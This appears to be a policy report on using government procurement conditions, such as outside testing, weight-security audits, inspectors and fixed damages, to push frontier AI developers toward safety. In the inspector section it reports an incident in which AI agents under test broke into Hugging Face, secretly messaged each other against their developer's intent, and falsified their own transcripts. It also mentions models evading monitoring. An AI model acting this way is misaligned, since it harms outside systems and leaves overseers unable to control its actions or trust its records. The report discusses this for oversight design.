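A threat to stop buying is weak if the buyer needs the product. In April 2026, the Trump administration was reconsidering the ban on Anthropic's products after about two months, according to GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* (2026). Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model that finds weaknesses in software, and government officials were interested in it. An agency that depends on a particular model for cyber defence will find it hard to give that model up over a missing safety report. Because there are only a few frontier developers, the agency may face the problem San Francisco had in 2007, when most of the uniform industry refused the city's conditions and the city exempted it.

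Near-free deals leave the government with little to withhold. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to supply federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. A developer probably loses money on such a deal, so ending it would save the company money. It accepts the loss in the hope that officials will get used to the product and pay for it later, and only the prospect of those sales gives it a reason to comply with the government's conditions. Some purchases also begin without the government setting any terms. GAO found that companies had sometimes introduced AI to agencies with no specific requirement for it, and that agencies sometimes used agreements outside the normal procurement rules.

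Competition among developers makes it easier for the government to replace one of them, but harder to impose a costly condition on the industry. In March, Claude was the only frontier model running on classified military networks, according to Fortune (2026). By early May, the Defense Department had agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX. The government quickly found suppliers willing to accept its terms, but those terms let the military use the models for lawful operational purposes and did not require expensive changes to training. A developer that accepted a costly safety condition would also bear the cost on the 99% of its sales where it competes with firms that had refused. Competition on price is already strong enough that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million in the third quarter.

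The government can also affect all of a developer's sales through regulation. In June 2026 a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to take two models offline. Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model, for fear that a similar order would cost it billions in revenue. A developer may accept a contract term it dislikes to stay on good terms with officials who have such powers. In that case, the government's influence comes from its regulatory powers rather than its purchases.

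### Uniforms, roads and AI

The same formula shows how much suppliers in other markets would pay to keep a public customer. The shares and margins for uniforms and roads are only illustrative.

| | Uniforms for one city | Road building | Frontier AI for US agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public buyer's share of the supplier's sales | 2% | 80% | 1% |
| Profit margin | 8% | 5% | 15% |
| Most the supplier would pay to comply across its business, as a share of revenue | 0.16% | 4% | 0.15% |
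| Other suppliers | Many | Several | Few |

A road builder that refuses the state's conditions may have to leave the industry, which helps explain why the CO2 Performance Ladder took hold in construction. A frontier developer is much closer to the uniform factory in how much it depends on government orders. The city is better placed than a government buying AI because it can limit its conditions to its own order and has more suppliers to choose from, even if most of them dislike its rules.

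Some developers depend on the government more than Anthropic does. SpaceX told investors that good relations with US agencies are critical to its business, because it sells them much more than AI. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell agencies cloud computing. The government might therefore have more leverage over these companies' AI than its AI purchases alone would give it, if it were willing to put the other contracts at risk.

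### Too small a customer, or an unusually important one

Developers' finances, as well as the government's 1% share, support the argument that it is too small a customer to have much leverage. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and OpenAI reportedly has $130 billion on its balance sheet. Neither needs federal contracts to survive. Anthropic also turned down the Pentagon's terms knowing the business was at risk. But it did so partly on principle, and a company might give in more easily if its only objection to a condition were the expense.

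Government contracts may influence a company more than their share of its revenue would suggest. The companies that won the recycled-content contracts that Chiappinelli and colleagues studied became cleaner even though the contracts were a tiny part of their revenue, but they may have been modernising anyway. Whitford (2026), in *US relationship with frontier AI developers takes the spotlight*, reports that the Trump administration is using federal contracts to influence frontier developers. This shows that officials expect contracts to give them influence, but not whether they are right.

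Both views could be right about different conditions. A government that provides 1% of a developer's revenue can plausibly get it to run extra tests, share the results or admit an outside inspector, because these cost millions of dollars a year rather than billions. The government is very unlikely to get the developer to slow all its training unless other governments or large companies demand the same, or the law requires it.

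Anthropic's sales records could show how much a government's buying decisions influence other customers. An economist could compare what defence contractors and similar companies without defence work spent on Claude before and after the ban of 27 February. If only the contractors cut their spending, other buyers were not following the government's lead, and an ordinary refusal to buy would probably cost a developer little more than the contract itself.

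The GSA clause offers another test because it has bound suppliers only since October. Researchers could run the same safety tests on the government and commercial versions of each model over the next few years. If both versions improve at companies that sell to agencies, and improve more than models from companies that don't, the clause is probably affecting how developers build all their models. If only the government version improves, that would suggest developers are treating it as a separate product.

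An agency could also learn what a safety measure costs by asking developers for two prices, one with the measure and one without. A developer that hoped to avoid the measure might exaggerate its cost, but if several developers quoted only a little more for it, the agency would know it could afford to require the measure.

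## Which features could serve as safety conditions for frontier AI

To write a safety condition that a frontier developer might accept, officials must decide which models it covers, what standard the developer must meet, who checks compliance, and what the penalty is for a breach. Ethical and green procurement schemes offer answers to all four questions, but hardly anyone has published a plan for applying them to frontier AI, so most of the lessons have to be inferred.

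### Published proposals

The most direct proposal is Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026). In May the advocacy group asked President Trump to give federal contracts only to developers that had completed a government-designed evaluation before release and received a "greenlight". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, would help develop the evaluation methods. Three weeks later Trump ordered agencies to set up a pre-release framework for frontier models but made it voluntary, according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026).

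According to CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, the US government made its cybersecurity framework a de facto standard by requiring contractors to follow it. Members of Congress and industry leaders have cited this as an example for AI. But the government was a major customer of many of those contractors, and it is not a major customer of most frontier developers.

The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) proposes that American states require suppliers to complete a fact sheet before winning a contract and before each renewal. The proposal focuses mainly on fairness and accountability in public services. Requiring a new fact sheet at renewal would also suit safety conditions, because a developer may have replaced its model several times by then. The proposal's analysis of AI contracts in California, Florida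 and Utah found that only 3% of provisions dealt with cybersecurity and 5.3% with transparency, so most states would have few existing provisions to build on.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, worries that safety conditions would become political. A government might first ask for guardrails against cyber weapons and later ask a developer to "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy". The worry is reasonable, given the federal rules on ideological neutrality. Officials can also use contracts to weaken safeguards, which EFF thought the GSA's March draft would have done.

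A narrow condition would be harder to misuse. It could list the dangers the tests cover, such as help with biological weapons, and leave out the model's opinions. Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants the government to publish its methods and findings, with exceptions for trade secrets and dangerous details. Reviewers would have to step aside while their agency was in litigation or a contract dispute with the developer. Because a later president could rewrite an executive order, the group wants Congress to put the system into law.

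### The model or the whole company

Officials can most easily justify conditions that apply to the model they are buying. For example, the Biden administration's rules for federal agencies buying AI, set out in *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024), concerned the AI system an agency acquired and how the agency would use it. The rules exempted national security systems and are no longer in force.

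A condition that covers only the models an agency buys leaves out models that the developer has not released. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The tests used several models, including one that OpenAI called a "highly-persistent internal model" (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Such a condition would have given an agency no rights over that model.

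Conditions could instead apply to the whole developer, as under the American equal-employment order, where a single contract could bring a company's whole workforce under the rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation likewise wants the government to select developers for review rather than individual models. Its proposal would cover developers that spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the past year, or that earn at least $500 million a year from AI. It would count affiliated companies together, so that a developer could not avoid review by splitting itself up. The group also suggests reviewing important internal uses of AI and requiring incident reports whether or not a developer has released the model.

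A contract could combine these ideas by requiring any such developer that sells to the government to perform a few duties for every frontier model it trains, including those it never plans to release. This goes further than the group's letter, which does not specify whether a contractor would have to submit such models.

Congress could authorise the condition for federal contracts, despite the objection that a government buying a chatbot should not regulate a company's private research. American courts rejected Wisconsin's blacklist partly on such grounds, but Wisconsin was acting in a field that Congress had given to a federal agency. A state would be on weaker ground if Congress passed its own law on frontier AI.

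In the EU, a buyer's conditions must be linked to the subject matter of the contract, which limits what the buyer can require. How the developer trained a model is arguably part of the model's production, so a city buying access to that model could ask how the developer tested and guarded it while only its own staff could use it. The city could not set the same conditions on a separate model that the developer never sells. No court seems to have decided how the link applies to an AI model, so even conditions on the model being bought carry some legal risk.

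Many agencies buy AI from resellers, which know little about how a developer trained the model. San Francisco's original sweatfree ordinance required clothing suppliers to name their factories. Agencies could similarly require a reseller to name the developer and the exact version of the model, and to provide a signed statement from the developer accepting the safety duties. This would bind developers that the GSA's current flow-down does not cover.

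### What the developer would have to do

Governments already require some developers to take safety measures, whether or not they sell to the public sector. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to write, follow and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also update it every year, report risk assessments to the state and protect whistleblowers, according to ZwillGen (2025). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can sign it to help show that they meet the AI Act's binding duties. The code's safety chapter covers only the most capable models.

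| | California's SB 53 | EU code | What a contract could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Developer publishes its own | Developer gives its own to the EU's AI Office | Minimum contents |
| Outside testing | Developer discloses whether it used outside testers | Usually required | Testers whom the developer does not choose |
| Incident reports | To the state | To the AI Office | To the buyer as well |
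| Security of model weights | Developer describes its practices | Developer sets a security goal and must meet it | An independent audit |

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model and remove its safeguards.

A published framework is the weakest of these standards if the developer chooses its contents. As with ISO 14001, a developer could set itself lax targets and meet them. To address this, the government could set minimum contents and bar the developer from weakening its framework during the contract. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, proposes a similar rule under which minimum standards could never fall below a level already set. Such a rule could lock in a test that researchers later find useless, so the government should be able to replace a test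 with a better one.

Outside testing is a stronger condition because it gives the buyer evidence that the developer did not produce. California's legislature considered mandatory audits but left them out of the final law, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. Illinois has since passed SB 315, which Mintz describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models.

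A contract condition adds less as more laws require the same thing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, in American states and abroad, on making developers publish and follow safety frameworks. A condition that merely repeated those laws would be easy for developers to accept and would change little except the penalty. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company of Anthropic's size, whereas damages of 20% on a $100 million contract would be $20 million.

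For severe risks, an audit of how the developer protects its weights may be the most valuable addition, because one audit covers every customer's model and theft of the weights can't be reversed. No older procurement scheme has a close equivalent, although the CO2 Performance Ladder shows that contractors will let an outside body audit the whole company when it helps them win work.

### Why one number is not enough

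A hospital can check a washing machine's efficiency with a meter, but there is no equally good way to measure how dangerous an AI system is, as a recent debate between OpenAI and Anthropic shows.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a huge collection of writing. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the N words that actually come next, then

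perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a model gives the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is 4. The model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A lower score means better prediction and usually a more capable model. (Real models predict fragments of words, and researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.)

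Pachocki suggested that developers agree not to go below certain levels until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. On 30 November OpenAI's leaders developed the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. A procurement contract would need a first limit, a body to check compliance and a penalty for breaking the rules. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's leaders did not propose any of these.

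Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but named three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese report on the article, describes them.

Loss doesn't reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards it for solving problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's index of general ability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

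Kaplan also thinks a developer could worsen a model's perplexity score with almost no effort and without making the model any weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text that contains the letter.

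A developer could do the same thing less obviously. For example, the developer of a model with a perplexity of 4 could make it give a probability of one in a trillion to 1% of the words in the test, chosen because they hardly matter. The model's perplexity would rise to about 5.2, though it would predict the other 99% as well as before.

A limit on pretraining could push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

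Evidence from open-weight models, which anyone can download, suggests that a perplexity limit would miss much of the growth in ability. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that ability among models with the same perplexity still rose about half as fast as it did among the best open-weight models (likely range 35% to 75%). The result may not apply to the leading developers, especially if a limit led them to put all their effort into later stages of training.

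Kaplan would also track a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit as a start, provided expert auditors look for manipulation and a third party settles disputes.

Perplexity would work better for government buyers as a trigger for extra testing than as a limit on which models they can buy, because agencies generally want the most capable model they can get. A contract could require the extra testing when any one of several measures passed a set level. To avoid it, a developer would have to manipulate every measure, including tests that the government kept secret. Nobody seems to have proposed this for procurement, though it follows the logic of OpenAI's thresholds.

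### An inspector with a right to enter

Factory workers have been coached and anti-trafficking plans have been missing, so buyers have good reason not to rely on a supplier's own assurances. San Francisco's contracts gave an independent monitor the right to check suppliers' compliance, but outside investigators have so far been able to examine AI developers only when invited.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the break-in at Hugging Face with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI invited the investigators and set the terms, as Wijk and colleagues disclose.

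| | San Francisco's monitor, original ordinance | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Source of access | The city's contract terms | OpenAI's invitation |
| Payment | From the city | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |
| What the investigators could examine | Any worksite, worker or required record | The incident and its lead-up, from 26 June to 13 July |
| Control over the report | Published by the monitor | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |

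Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of those joined the attack. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. The investigation was serious, and OpenAI cooperated more than many clothing factories have.

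OpenAI still decided what the public could learn. It limited the public report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas the investigators' private report had over 100. It also excluded a later break-in to its own systems from the investigation. The investigators reported no important redactions beyond those they described, but they admitted that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions.

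A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access that American investigators have after a plane crash, imposed by law if necessary. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

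A procurement contract could grant this access without a new law. The developer would agree in advance that, after a serious incident, a monitor chosen by the government could interview staff, read the relevant records and publish its findings. The monitor would not have to please the developer to keep its access. Several governments could fund the monitor through dues, as public bodies fund Electronics Watch. This is an extrapolation from the sweatfree and electronics schemes, and none of the AI procurement proposals described above includes it.

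Developers could object that inspectors might leak secrets worth billions of dollars. This risk is real, and more serious than in inspections of shirt factories. The contract could let the developer redact technical details that would help competitors or attackers, but give a third party the final decision on disputed redactions. It could also require inspectors to work on the developer's premises, as METR's team did.

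Another difficulty is that few people can do this work. METR's team had so much material that it relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, although it thought they were often unreliable. The agents under investigation also looked for ways to falsify their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated contained some small falsification. Investigators could check Dong Thanh II's payrolls by talking to its workers, but an AI agent's account of itself may be no more reliable than its transcript. A monitor would therefore also need records the agents could not alter.

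The government's own testers, at CAISI, have evaluated OpenAI's and Anthropic's models under agreements from 2024. An essay in Lawfare warns that oversight could come to depend on classified tests, contract clauses and pressure on suppliers, which outsiders can only partly see and find hard to challenge. Publishing the contract terms and at least a summary of each test result would answer much of this objection. San Francisco opened its suppliers to outside scrutiny in a similar way, by making its factory lists public.

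### A tender with three bidders

Suppose an agency wants a general-purpose AI model for two years. It borrows the CO2 Performance Ladder's method and subtracts 4% from a bid's price, for comparison only, for each safety level the developer reaches. Every bidder must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The levels add to this:

- Level 1 requires outside testing of the model that the agency will use.
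- Level 2 extends the testing to every frontier model the developer trains, before its staff use that model widely.
- Level 3 adds a security audit of the weights and a monitor with a right of access.

| Bidder | Price | Level | Discount | Price for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 million | 3 | 12% | $88.00 million |
| B | $92 million | 1 | 4% | $88.32 million |
| C | $89 million | None | None | $89.00 million |

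A wins, and the agency pays $11 million more than C asked. Without its certificate, A would have had to cut its price by more than $11.68 million to beat B. If level 3 costs A $15 million over the two years, A would need two such contracts to justify the expense. As with the Ladder, the scheme therefore works better if many public bodies accept the same certificate.

In the United States, the agency could run such a tender if its procurement rules allowed it. A European buyer would have trouble using level 2, since it rewards testing of models unrelated to the contract.

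The discount lets developers refuse the safety measures and still compete on price. That is a sensible compromise for carbon emissions, because a tonne saved is worth the same whoever saves it. It is less sensible for the security of model weights, because one careless developer can have a dangerous model stolen however careful the others are. The agency might therefore want to make the security audit compulsory and give discounts only for the other safety measures.

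Making everything compulsory could leave the agency with no valid bid. Suppose the agency requires level 3 from every bidder, but A refuses to admit the monitor and offers only level 2. San Francisco's 2007 rule would let the agency choose the most compliant bidder if its price was no more than 15% above the lowest. The lowest bid is $89 million, so the limit is $102.35 million and A can still win. Under the city's current rule, officials could waive the condition and buy from C. The older rule is better here because it gives each developer a reason to comply a little more fully than its rivals.

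A would then have to follow a compliance plan. San Francisco gave its clothing suppliers up to two or three years to comply, but an AI developer might train several new models in that time. A plan for AI should therefore tie its deadline to events, for example by requiring A to admit the monitor before training its next frontier model. Gradual compliance suits some duties better than others. An agency can wait six months for a better incident report, but a developer with poor security could have its model weights stolen within those months.

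### Penalties

Fixed damages suit safety conditions because most breaches cause no loss that the government could prove. If a developer skips a required test and nothing happens, the agency would struggle to show that it was worse off. With a fixed sum, the agency does not have to prove its loss. However, American courts can refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a punishment, so a statute might have to authorise it.

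The damages have to be large enough that the expected loss, given the chance of discovery, exceeds what the company saves by breaking the condition. Suppose A could save $8 million by using a new model internally without running the tests that level 2 requires, and the contract sets damages at 20% of the contract price, or $20 million. If the monitor has a 30% chance of finding out, A expects to lose $6 million and does better by skipping the tests. If access to training records raises the chance to 50%, the expected loss is $10 million, and A does better by running them.

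Damages could also discourage honesty. Workers at Cal-Comp kept quiet about their recruitment fees partly because they feared that customers would leave, and a developer might hide an incident if reporting it meant paying $20 million. The contract should impose damages for failing to report an incident and for skipping precautions, but not for an incident that the developer promptly reports. Airlines and hospitals use similar rules to learn about near misses.

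Suspension, which the federal clause already allows, is a stronger threat than damages if the agency can switch to another model. Agencies could make the threat more believable by keeping a second supplier ready, which costs money even if they never need it.

### Where AI differs from factories and buses

A monitor can check what a factory pays its workers, and the factory can repay those it has cheated, as Cal-Comp did. But an AI catastrophe could kill people, and no payment could undo that. Even if the contract set damages at the full contract value of $100 million, the sum would be tiny compared with the harm, and the developer might no longer exist to pay it. A safety condition therefore has to work before anything goes wrong, which means the government must pay for checks that may never appear to have achieved anything.

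It would also be very hard to learn whether the condition worked. Suppose each of five developers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a safety condition halves it. Over ten years, the chance of no catastrophe is about 61% without the condition and 78% with it, so a decade without disaster would be weak evidence that the condition had helped. Economists used yearly workforce reports to study the equal-employment order, but they would have no equivalent here. They would have to study more common events, such as near misses, failed security tests and models that evade monitoring, and hope that these track the risk of a catastrophe.

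Whistleblowers can reveal that an AI developer skipped a test, but not a danger that no test has found. The developer's staff may believe that their model is safe and be wrong. In a factory, by contrast, somebody usually knows about abuses. For example, a worker knows that the fire exit is locked, even if the inspector doesn't.

The most basic difference between labor conditions and AI safety conditions is who can be harmed by companies outside the contract. If a city's condition covers only the workers who sew its uniforms, those workers can benefit even if no other factory changes. A safety condition on one AI developer protects the public much less if a rival that never sells to the government trains an equally dangerous model without precautions. The government could offer every developer the same discount, but a developer that doesn't want government business can ignore the offer.
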